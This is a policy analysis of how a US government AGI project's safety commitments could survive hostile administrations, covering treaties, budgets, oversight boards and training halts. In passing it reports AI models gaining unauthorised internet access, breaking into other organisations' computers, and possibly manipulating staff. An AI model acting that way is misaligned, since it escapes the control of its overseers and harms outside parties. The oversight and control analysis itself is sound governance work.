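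The first is what they sell. The university did not sell warheads, so it lost no sales by reporting a defect in one. Suppose an AI company earns a $60 million fee for running the state project and $12 billion a year from selling similar models. A safety finding that delayed those sales by a month could cost it $1 billion, nearly 17 times the fee. Cutting the fee, as the Energy Department did at Los Alamos, would hardly influence the company's decision about whether to report the finding.

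The rules require research centers to be free of conflicts of interest, but the ban on centers competing for federal research contracts does not cover their parent companies. An AI company could set up a subsidiary to run the project and keep bidding for federal work itself. A contract for a state AGI project would need stricter terms, such as barring the people who assess the models from owning shares in the parent company.

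Expertise is a harder problem. An agency that sponsors a research center is supposed to know enough to judge the center's work. The Energy Department and its predecessors have been learning about nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and even they missed what was happening at Los Alamos. The federal AI testing center is far younger and smaller. The government would be tempted to rely on the contractor to find and report its own problems, which would be much riskier than relying on an operator with no competing business.

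Red teams would be harder to arrange too. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia compete for prestige and money, but one department funds all three, and they can share secrets. Rival AI companies would be reluctant to show one another how their models work. They might also judge a competitor too harshly, or too leniently in the hope of the same treatment later. Experts from a university-run laboratory with no models to sell would probably be more reliable, if the government paid enough to recruit them. They would also have to assess each model before the project used it, since an annual report could describe a model the project had already replaced.

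A contractor can also become too important to discipline. AT&T, then the American telephone monopoly, ran Sandia through its manufacturing arm from 1949 to 1993 without taking a profit. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate that arm from AT&T. The Defense Department argued against a break-up because of AT&T's military work, and a settlement in 1956 left the company intact. An AI company running a state project might expect similar help against a regulator.

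The government can replace the operator of Los Alamos because it owns the laboratory. If an AI company owned the data centers and the model, the government couldn't replace the company without starting over, so its threats to do so would not be very credible. A contract that gave the government ownership of both would solve this problem, but it would also let a later administration that disliked the project's safety rules transfer the project to a more compliant company.

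## Do treaty obligations bind a later government?

A new administration can replace a contractor, but not the governments of the countries that signed a treaty with its predecessor. Those governments can protest, retaliate or stop cooperating if the United States withdraws. They usually can't make it stay, because most treaties let a member leave after giving notice, and presidents now routinely give that notice without asking Congress.

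A treaty creates a legal duty, and it may also give a government practical reasons not to quit, because its partners have contributed money or built parts, or would respond in kind. In the American cases, these practical reasons have protected programs better than the legal duty has.

### Three ways in and out

In international law, any binding agreement between countries is a treaty. In American law, the word covers only agreements that the Senate has approved.

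| Form | How the United States joins | How it leaves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate approves, then the president ratifies | Presidents give notice alone, though some members of Congress say they need approval | The NATO treaty |
| Agreement approved by both houses | Congress passes an ordinary law | Presidents claim they can give notice alone unless Congress has limited this | NAFTA, the 1990s trade agreement with Canada and Mexico |
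| Executive agreement | The president signs on his own authority | The president ends it on his own authority | The 1973 Vietnam peace agreement |

*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) cites estimates that well over nine-tenths of American agreements never go to the Senate as treaties. Agreements that rest on the president's authority are the easiest to reverse. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a vote in Congress, Donald Trump left it in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026.

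Approval by both houses of Congress may add little protection. The Office of Legal Counsel (2018), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that Trump could withdraw from NAFTA without Congress's consent because Congress had approved the exit clause without limiting who could use it. Congress had also required an easy exit, since under American trade law an agreement qualifies for a fast-track vote only if the country can eventually leave on six months' notice or less. No court tested the opinion, because Trump negotiated a replacement that Congress approved.

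Congress isn't bound either. If it passes a law that contradicts an earlier treaty, American courts apply the new law, although the United States still owes its treaty partners what it promised.

### Who may take the country out?

The Constitution sets out how the United States enters a treaty but not how it leaves one. In 1798 Congress ended four treaties with France by statute. For the next century, presidents generally ended treaties with the approval of Congress or the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). Presidents began ending treaties alone around 1900, and this gradually became the norm.

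In December 1978 Jimmy Carter announced that he would recognise the government in Beijing and end a 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued because Carter hadn't asked for their approval. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) without hearing oral argument. Four justices thought the president and Congress should settle such disputes themselves. Lewis Powell reasoned more narrowly that Congress as a body had not formally opposed Carter. If it had, he wrote, the Court would have had a duty to decide. Only William Brennan addressed whether Carter had acted lawfully, and he thought Carter had, because presidents decide which foreign governments to recognise.

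The Court therefore didn't rule that presidents may withdraw from any treaty on their own, but the executive branch has since claimed an even broader power. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' warning before a president gave notice of withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty, which let 34 countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) called this requirement unconstitutional because, in its view, only the president may decide to withdraw. The Congressional Research Service's *OLC* (2021) notes that no court has adopted this view.

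Trump gave the other countries notice on May 22, 2020, and the United States left six months later. If he had waited the 120 days, he couldn't have given notice before September 19, and the exit would have taken effect in March 2021. Biden would have been president for two months by then and could have cancelled it.

In December 2023 Congress passed the kind of law that Powell had found missing. It forbids a president to suspend or leave the NATO treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and it bars spending on a withdrawal. Marco Rubio, then a senator and now Trump's secretary of state, was one of its two lead sponsors. In April 2026 Trump said he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026).

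Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026) summarises a half-day discussion in July among lawyers and congressional staff about whether the law would hold. Participants generally thought Congress would have the better argument, because a president is in his weakest constitutional position when he defies a statute. They were less sure that anyone could bring the case. Individual members of Congress probably can't sue over an injury to Congress as a whole. An earlier Senate version set up a process for either chamber to sue, but negotiators dropped that process from the final law. Defence companies with NATO contracts could show a loss, but few would want to sue the administration. NATO also employs some Americans directly, though perhaps fewer than 100.

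Even a court ruling against withdrawal might do little to preserve the alliance. The treaty requires the United States to do very little from day to day, so a president could stay in NATO and leave key posts empty or block exercises. Some allied governments worry more about this than about a formal exit. A bipartisan bill introduced in September, the NATO Shield Act, would make the president consult Congress within 72 hours of considering withdrawal and would end any withdrawal after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Raufoglu (2026), in *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*). It wouldn't stop a president who stayed in NATO from neglecting or obstructing it.

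British law gives the legislature a clearer role. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed Parliament's approval before giving notice to leave the European Union.

### The space station that survived by one vote

The International Space Station is the best American example of foreign partners helping a program survive. Ronald Reagan proposed a station in 1984, and Europe, Canada and Japan joined as partners in 1988. By 1993 NASA had repeatedly redesigned the station but launched no part of it. On June 23 of that year, the House voted 216 to 215 against ending the program. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that lawmakers blamed the close vote on pressure to cut the budget and the arrival of more than 100 new members.

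The same week, the House voted 280 to 150 to end the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas, according to AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993). Congress cancelled the collider that October.

The Clinton administration brought Russia into the station program later that year. It wanted Russian equipment and experience, and it hoped to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to hostile governments. It also wanted to win more votes in Congress, and Logsdon and Millar (2001) judged in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* that it succeeded in doing so.

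| House vote on ending the station | For ending it | Against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 181 | 237 | 56 |
| June 23, 1993 | 215 | 216 | 1 |
| June 28, 1993 | 196 | 220 | 24 |
| June 29, 1994 | 155 | 278 | 123 |

The votes support a weaker version of that claim. The margin grew from 1 to 24 in five days, months before Russia joined, and NASA's administrator credited the White House's lobbying. The station had also won by 56 votes in 1992, so part of the recovery may have been a return to normal. AIP's *House Votes to Approve Space Station Funding by Huge Margin* (1994) listed the agreement with Russia as one of several causes, along with a redesign and lower costs. Europe, Canada and Japan had been partners for five years when the station survived by one vote, so having foreign partners did not guarantee a safe majority. Russia probably helped because it gave members who cared little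 about space a foreign-policy reason to vote yes.

The collider and the station differed in more than foreign funding. The collider had attracted very little foreign money, but its estimated cost had also more than doubled, and it had contractors in far fewer states than the station did.

Congress kept rejecting attempts to end the space station. The Congressional Research Service (2002) counted 22 such attempts in NASA's funding bills from 1991 to 2000. In January 1998, fifteen governments signed a new station agreement, which the United States treats as an executive agreement. It creates only a weak legal duty, because any partner may leave on one year's notice and each partner's financial obligations depend on its legislature providing the money.

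The partners' investments made leaving much harder than the agreement did. The Congressional Research Service (2003) reported that Europe, Canada and Japan expected to spend about $11 billion. They built laboratories and a robotic arm that were useless without the rest of the station. NASA also came to depend on its partners. After the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, NASA grounded its other shuttles for more than two years, and Russian spacecraft carried the crews to and from the station.

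Russian engines help keep the International Space Station in orbit, and the American side supplies much of its electricity, so neither country could easily run its half alone. This dependence continued after relations worsened. In July 2022, five months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would leave the project after 2024, but it later agreed to stay until 2028.

The partners protected the station's existence better than its contents. In 2005 NASA cancelled a centrifuge laboratory that Japan was already building for it.

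### CERN and its yearly bill

Members of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, have a firmer legal duty to fund it. Its founding convention, signed in 1953, requires each member country to pay a share of the budget based on its national income. The members set the budget together in a council, so a government that wants to pay less must persuade the others or leave. A national parliament can't cut its country's share on its own the way Congress can cut a laboratory's budget each year.

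A member that gives notice of withdrawal leaves at the end of the following financial year. A government that gives notice in 2027 therefore remains a member until the end of 2028, which is nearly two years away if it gives notice in January and about one year away if it gives notice in December.

Spain left CERN in the late 1960s because of the cost and rejoined in 1983. CERN carried on because the other members kept paying, and even Germany, the largest contributor, pays only about a fifth of the budget. In December 1994, a year after Congress cancelled the Texas collider, CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider. CERN's founding convention helped, but so did an existing tunnel, which made the collider much cheaper to build.

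### When partners had little to withhold

The United States has left agreements easily when the other members could do little to hurt it in return. The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In February 2019 the Trump administration, with NATO's support, accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile. The administration gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal and suspended its own obligations at once. The United States left on August 2 and tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later. Russia couldn't deter the withdrawal by threatening to build banned missiles, because the administration believed Russia had already built them.

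When the United States left Open Skies, its allies objected, but they had little to withhold because American satellites already collected better images than the treaty flights did. A Senate committee had predicted in 1993 that the treaty would be "of marginal direct benefit to the United States". Biden chose not to rejoin, and Russia left in December 2021. Rejoining might also have raised a legal problem. Brookings' *Congress's Control Over Treaties* notes that no president had ever re-entered a Senate-approved treaty.

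On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered the government to withdraw "as soon as possible" from 66 international bodies, 31 of them connected to the United Nations. In the memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), he cited his authority under the Constitution and "the laws of the United States" but didn't name a statute.

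The bodies on the list differ in legal status. The Senate approved the UN climate convention in 1992, and a member can leave only after a year's notice. The Freedom Online Coalition is an informal group of governments. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs is an office inside the UN, so a country can't resign from it separately. For UN bodies, the memorandum therefore defines withdrawal as ending participation and funding "to the extent permitted by law". The list also includes the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, created in the 1990s to give former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work. Clinton brought Russia into the space station partly for the same reason, but the center had no hardware that Americans depended on.

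A notice period can still matter if an election falls within it. The law under which the United States joined the World Health Organization requires a year's notice to leave. Trump gave notice in July 2020, and Biden cancelled it on his first day in office. Trump gave notice again on the first day of his second term, so the year would run out long before another president could cancel it. The organisation has argued that the second withdrawal is invalid because the same law requires the United States to pay its dues first, but the United States has not restored its funding or staff.

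### What would an AI treaty need?

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty would do little to restrain a state AGI project, because countries that join it can leave on about three months' notice and don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security.

Researchers and campaigners have since proposed stricter agreements. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. No such agreement appears close. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a detailed draft titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial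 Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order, and track AI chips to verify compliance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

Other proposals would have countries build advanced AI together. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Hadshar and MacAskill suggest learning from Intelsat, the American-led consortium that built the first global satellite network.

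Suppose two countries, A and B, agree to limit the size of their training runs, and either may leave on twelve months' notice. Each already owns data centers that could complete a run above the limit in four months. Country A has a new government that wants to build a larger model.

| | A waits until the notice period ends | A cheats at once and inspectors find out in a month | A cheats at once and there are no inspectors |
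|---|---|---|---|
| B learns of the plan | When A gives notice | After 1 month | Perhaps never |
| A finishes its model | After 16 months | After 4 months | After 4 months |
| Time B has to respond | 16 months | 3 months | Perhaps none |

If A obeys the clause, both countries can start training after month twelve, and A gains no lead. But if B first needs 18 months to build data centers, it starts training six months after A. The notice period must be at least as long as the slower country needs to catch up, or the other country can still gain a lead by leaving.

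If A cheats, the twelve months are irrelevant, and inspectors must detect the run early enough for B to respond before it ends. Limiting chips as well as training runs would give them more time. If A had to spend nine months installing more chips first, it would need 13 months instead of four, and inspectors can see a new data center more easily than a change in what an old one is computing. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly limited centrifuges and uranium stocks, which lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb from a few months to about a year. But the deal was legally weak. It was a political commitment, not a treaty, and Trump abandoned it in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

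A twelve-month clause also gives little protection against a new president, who could give notice in the first three years of the term and complete the exit before the next inauguration. The notice period would have to exceed four years to guarantee that another election came first, and few governments would accept that wait when AI can change greatly in months. A shorter clause could also require Congress's approval, but that requirement would face the same doubts as the NATO law. The treaty would also need to restrict suspension, or a government could stop complying on the day it gave notice, as the United States did with the INF Treaty.

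The partner's ability to respond is the hardest condition to meet. An ally that only buys American AI services could do little but complain. The Netherlands has more influence because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But chips already installed would keep working if ASML stopped deliveries. A joint project could divide the equipment among its members, as the space station does, so that none could train the largest models alone. This would slow the work and give more people a chance to steal the model.

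China could respond by training a larger model. That threat would deter an American government that feared a race, but not one that expected to win.

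## Which safety commitments could a state AGI project lock in, and how?

A treaty would restrain a state AGI project only while other countries could impose serious consequences for leaving it. The project's everyday limits would have to come from American law, which so far contains almost none.

### What exists in late 2026

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to develop AGI. It also recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies, which would make the program costly to cancel. The commission proposed nothing similar to protect safety rules, and Congress hasn't created the program.

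Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued for copying the Apollo Moon program rather than the Manhattan Project. Both cost about 0.4% of national output a year, or roughly $100 billion today, but Apollo was public and civilian. They worry that a secret military project would lose the public's trust and provoke a race with China. Openness could also help safety rules last, because people can sue for test results that a law requires the government to publish.

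The closest thing to such a program is the Genesis Mission, which Donald Trump created by executive order in November 2025. It uses the Energy Department's supercomputers, data and laboratories to build AI for scientific research. It isn't an AGI project, though a later president could try to turn it into one.

The White House's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) shows how little a president can lock in alone. It makes several tasks "subject to available appropriations", since a president can't appropriate money. It gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. It requires vetting for the system's users, but no tests for dangerous abilities in the models. The energy secretary reports on the mission to the president every year, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) noted that the order gives Congress no formal role.

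The Genesis Mission had 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reported $159 million in new awards that month. The mission's director, Darío Gil, has spent months asking Congress for more money, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission. The House Appropriations Committee backs the mission in its energy bill, which covers only fiscal 2027.

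On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of the company's directors makes sure that problems get fixed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump compared the accord to "a constitution" and called it "morally binding". But it is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. The signatories left open whether Congress should later put the measures into law.

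A week earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had unveiled a far stricter bill. It would ban artificial superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described the bill as unlikely to pass. Neither chamber appears to have acted on it, and it will lapse in January. The new Democratic majority could reintroduce it, but Trump could veto it.

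The bill's effect on a state project would depend on its wording. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which would cover AGI. Press reports from the day of the unveiling mention only AI that exceeds people. The ban applies to any "person or entity", and American courts presume that "person" in a statute doesn't include the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. A ban meant to cover the government's own project should therefore name the federal government.

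Some members of Congress have at least considered a government takeover. According to the copy on Congress.wiki, Senate bill S. 2938 would have the energy secretary develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization, and send Congress a plan for federal oversight within 360 days.

### A design with four checkpoints

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) used expert interviews to work out what rules a state project would need. She takes no position on whether the government should start one.

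Her design begins with the technical teams reporting to the project's leaders every quarter, whenever a model shows an ability on a set list, and whenever the project's "effective compute" grows by a set factor. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more hardware, so halving the computing needed for a given result doubles effective compute. When she wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If a project's effective compute grew a hundredfold, the doubling rule would trigger six rounds of tests, the fourfold rule three and the sixfold rule two.

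Urgent warnings would go to the president through a channel modelled on CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a critical warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Staff who thought the project was taking too much risk could bring their case to an independent panel, and a surrogate could speak for them to keep them anonymous.

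The project would also set pause thresholds, which are abilities so dangerous that work must stop until the project has effective safeguards. The reporting thresholds would be lower, to give some warning. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once through a senior colleague on duty. That colleague would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever called the halt would have to justify it within about an hour, and longer halts would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt.

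Even without an emergency, each model would have to stop at four kinds of checkpoint:

- before pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data
- after pre-training, before the team refines the model for particular uses
- before the project's own staff start using the model, for example to speed up research
- before the model gains access to more systems, data or computing power

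At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The project could continue only if a supermajority of its board agreed. Similarly, designers of nuclear reactors must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so she concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A government that adopted her rules but wanted AGI quickly might therefore regret them at the first checkpoint.

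The board would consist of civilian experts, and an act of Congress would give it the power to approve or forbid each step. It would judge only technical safety, not strategy. Her models for choosing its members are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Nine months after she wrote, *Trump v. Slaughter* removed most of the legal protection for members of such boards, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board now has only one member.

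Congress would therefore have to define the supermajority as a fixed number of votes, such as four on a board of five. If the law required only four-fifths of the members who vote, a president could dismiss two sceptics and get a unanimous vote from the other three.

### What the companies promised in 2026

AI companies adopted some similar rules in 2026, mostly after their models had misbehaved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company now requires safety cases, and it reviews a model before staff may use it and again before release. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

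Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger ones. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

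| | Hastings-Woodhouse's design | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leads to a pause | A listed ability, a staff member's alarm or a missing safety case | A model's access to the internet led to the autumn pause | The company chose to delay, without an incident |
| Review before staff use a new model | Safety case and a board supermajority | Safety case and company review | A 14-day wait before some research uses |
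| Who can change the rule | Congress | The company | The company |

The last row matters most for whether the rules survive. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision that The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists among the complaints of Anthropic's critics. An earlier version of its policy had let it lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a state project would have an advantage, because a single national project could set one threshold without worrying that an American competitor would ignore it. But it would still have foreign competitors, and its leaders could cite them as a reason to lower safeguards.

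### Matching commitments to devices

Five commitments cover most of the safety measures in these proposals. Each needs a different combination of devices and has a weak point that a hostile president would probably look for first.

| Commitment | Devices that could protect it | Route of reversal that would still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Halting at a risk threshold | A statute that names the threshold and bans spending on a model that crosses it; a treaty with a country able to respond | Redirection: an order to use easier tests or call the model an update |
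| A safety case before each stage | A statute that forbids the next stage without four votes from a confirmed board | Dismissal: the president replaces the members who object |
| Outside evaluators' access | A legal right of access; contracts with cancellation charges; evaluators who work for Congress | Redirection: an order that classifies the work or withdraws security clearances |
| A protected safety budget | A trust fund with permanent spending authority, or no-year money committed early | Defunding: a rescission of whatever the evaluators haven't committed |
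| Reporting to Congress | A statute with fixed dates, and a duty to brief Congress directly if a report is late | Dismissal: the president removes the authors before they report |

Repeal would defeat all five commitments, but it takes the most votes. Impoundment threatens the budget, and it also threatens the evaluators' access if they can't pay their staff.

The halting rule is the hardest to protect because someone has to measure the risk. A limit on computing power is easy to check but soon goes out of date, while a limit on what a model can do is closer to the danger but requires difficult tests. Hastings-Woodhouse wants tests that measure the catastrophic ability directly, such as whether a model can guide an amateur through making and releasing a biological weapon. These tests would be expensive, and officials who wanted a model to pass could substitute simpler ones. The law could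 assume that a model has crossed the threshold until a valid test shows otherwise, so that a missing or invalid test would stop the project.

A contract can't guarantee outside evaluators continued access to a secret state project. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), in October the company gave six people from the nonprofit METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In a secret state project, the same people would need security clearances, which the president controls, and courts rarely second-guess a decision to withdraw one. The government could keep paying evaluators after ending their access. GAO is a partial answer because its staff work for Congress. A draft bill from Rep. Trahan's office would define "independent verification organizations" in law, but that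 definition wouldn't give them access to a classified data center.

Reporting to Congress is probably the easiest commitment to lock in. It costs little and doesn't stop the project, so a president has less reason to attack it, and the nuclear laboratory directors' duty to report is a tested model. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the project, an internal watchdog with the power to demand records. But Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in his first week back in office in January 2025, so the project shouldn't rely on one official's report. Its staff should also be able to warn Congress. Existing law protects contractors who disclose "a substantial and specific danger" to the public, which may be impossible to prove for an accident that has never happened. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would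 make a catastrophe less likely.

### January 2029

In one scenario, Congress founds the project by statute in mid-2027. The president wants the project, and Congress demands safety rules in exchange for its votes.

The law creates a five-member board and requires four votes at each checkpoint. It funds the project at $10 billion a year, one year at a time. Safety evaluation gets $600 million of no-year money, and by the end of 2028 the evaluators have committed $350 million of it to outside contracts. A company runs the project, but the government owns the data centers and the models. Congress couldn't agree on numbers for the risk thresholds, so it told the president to set them by executive order.

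In January 2029 a new president takes office, convinced that the safety rules are helping China catch up. The president's party has a majority in the House and 52 seats in the Senate.

On the first day, the president revokes the order that set the thresholds, so the law still requires the project to halt at a threshold that no longer exists. The president also dismisses the three board members who take the rules most seriously, which is probably legal after *Slaughter*, and suspends the outside evaluators' clearances on the pretext of a review. If the founders also signed an agreement with allies, the president can give notice of withdrawal, and if the notice period is six months, the United States is out by late July.

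The requirement for four board votes is the one safeguard that still holds. The president left only two members on the board by dismissing the sceptics, so the project can't lawfully start training its next model. But any model that passed its checkpoints before January can keep running, and the staff can use it for whatever the old board approved.

By April 30, the end of the first hundred days, the Senate may have confirmed two new board members who share the president's views. Confirmation takes a simple majority, and since 2025 the Senate has been able to approve large groups of nominees in one vote. With those two members, the board would have four votes friendly to the president, and the safety case would become a formality.

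An impatient president might not wait. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel could declare in February that the four-vote rule unconstitutionally limits the president's authority, and the project could start training the next day. Officials who spent money in violation of the statute would risk prosecution, but the Justice Department, which issued the opinion, would have to prosecute them. A dismissed board member can sue to get the job back and an evaluator can sue for unpaid bills, but neither can easily persuade a judge to stop a training run.

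The government can meanwhile end the evaluators' contracts, because federal contracts normally let it do so for its own convenience if it pays the costs of winding them up. The evaluators then receive some of their $350 million but stop testing.

In the first budget cycle, the president proposes to rescind the $250 million that the evaluators hadn't committed, and both chambers agree by simple majority within 45 days. The president then asks Congress to fund the project generously for fiscal 2030, which starts in October 2029, but requests nothing for evaluation.

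The opposition does have some power here. A regular spending bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the president's party needs eight from the opposition, which can refuse to fund the project unless the bill pays for outside evaluators and forbids training without their report. Repealing the checkpoints also takes 60 votes. The majority could try reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass with 51 votes, but the Senate's rules exclude provisions that have no real effect on spending or revenue. It would be hard to present the repeal of a requirement for four votes on a safety board as a budget matter.

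By October 2029 the statute is still in force. The board meets and the reports arrive on time, but the president's allies write them. Congress still has the evaluators' reports from before January, which show what the old standards were. A later president could restore real checkpoints without a new law by setting thresholds and appointing a serious board, but couldn't untrain any model trained in the meantime.

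In this example, which party controls the Senate matters more than any clause in the statute. If the other party controls it, far more of the safety commitments survive. The Senate can reject the rescission, and it can refuse to confirm new board members, so the project can't lawfully pass another checkpoint. The president still has the Justice Department's opinion and control of clearances.

The founders could have avoided the first day's losses fairly easily. If they had written even rough thresholds into the statute, the president couldn't have revoked them by order. If they had required the board's approval every six months to keep using each model, dismissing the board's members would also have shut down the older models once those approvals expired.

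### When the founders are the threat

The example gives the new president something to fight over because it assumes the project is unfinished in January 2029, but the project might finish before then. If it trains its decisive model in 2028, the government that wrote the safety rules must also obey them when they become inconvenient.

Most insulating devices do little in that case. Staggered terms delay a later president's control of a board, but the founding president fills every seat on a new one. The founders also choose the contractor, set the first thresholds and decide what to classify. They may start without Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act might let a president take over the country's advanced AI development by compelling companies to accept government contracts, though it is disputed whether this would work without Congress or the courts. A project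 that began this way could have safety rules, but the same president could drop them.

Founders can ignore their own rules even when the leadership doesn't change. According to Basu, on the day OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, *The New York Times* reported that staff had warned its executives about safety. The same executives who had made the promises dismissed the warnings, and months later OpenAI's models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

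Rules that restrain founders have to give power to someone else from the start. Congress could forbid the first training run until the Senate had confirmed a full board, and require the president to choose board members from a list of qualified experts. The National Academy of Sciences already keeps such a list for the nuclear weapons safety board. Congress could also let the project's authority to train new models expire every 12 months. Members would then have to read the evaluators' latest report and vote again for training to continue, including during the period when the project's decisions mattered most.

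Founders normally don't want a program's authority to expire, because that makes the program easier to end. Congress would probably renew it most years without much thought. But if the project were unsafe, opponents could end its authority just by blocking renewal.

### Protecting the rules without protecting the project

Measures that secure a project's money and staff can also make the project harder to stop. One example is the multi-year contracts that the US-China Commission recommended. Suppose the government has agreed to pay a company $20 billion a year for computing power for four years. A six-month halt would then waste $10 billion, and opponents of a halt would cite that loss whenever officials discussed whether to continue. If the company had data centers in 20 states, the 40 senators from those states would also face pressure to keep the project running.

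The government could instead give the safety work long-term funding and fund the rest of the project one year at a time. If Congress failed to agree on the annual funding, the evaluators would keep working and the training would stop. The rest of the project shouldn't hold large unspent balances, since contractors can work through a funding lapse on money they already have.

A contractor also needs a reason to accept a halt. An operator that earns $60 million a year only while it trains models loses $5 million for every month it stops. The contract could keep paying $5 million a month during a safety halt, so that the company neither gained nor lost by reporting a problem. A company that sells similar models commercially would still have a much larger interest in avoiding a halt. Taxpayers would also be paying the fee while the machines sat idle, but it would be far less than the computing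 bill.

The Impoundment Control Act protects programs from hostile presidents, but it could also be used against a president who halts the project for safety reasons. If Congress has appropriated $10 billion for training and the president halts the project for a year, opponents may argue that the president is unlawfully withholding the money. The act allows delays for contingencies or where another law specifically provides for them, so the founding statute should state that a safety halt is a lawful reason not to spend.

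### Easy to stop, hard to resume

Hastings-Woodhouse's rules deliberately make it easier to stop a training run than to restart it. One worried engineer can stop a run, but restarting it after a serious alarm can require a supermajority of the board. Factories and building sites use similar rules. At Toyota, for example, any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production if something looks wrong. This approach makes sense if missing a danger could do far more harm than losing time to a needless halt.

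The time lost to mistaken halts depends mainly on how quickly someone can lift them. If 1,000 people may stop a run and each raises a false alarm once in 1,000 months, the project gets about one false alarm a month. It loses 12 hours a year if each alarm takes an hour to clear, but 24 weeks a year if only the board can clear them and takes two weeks each time.

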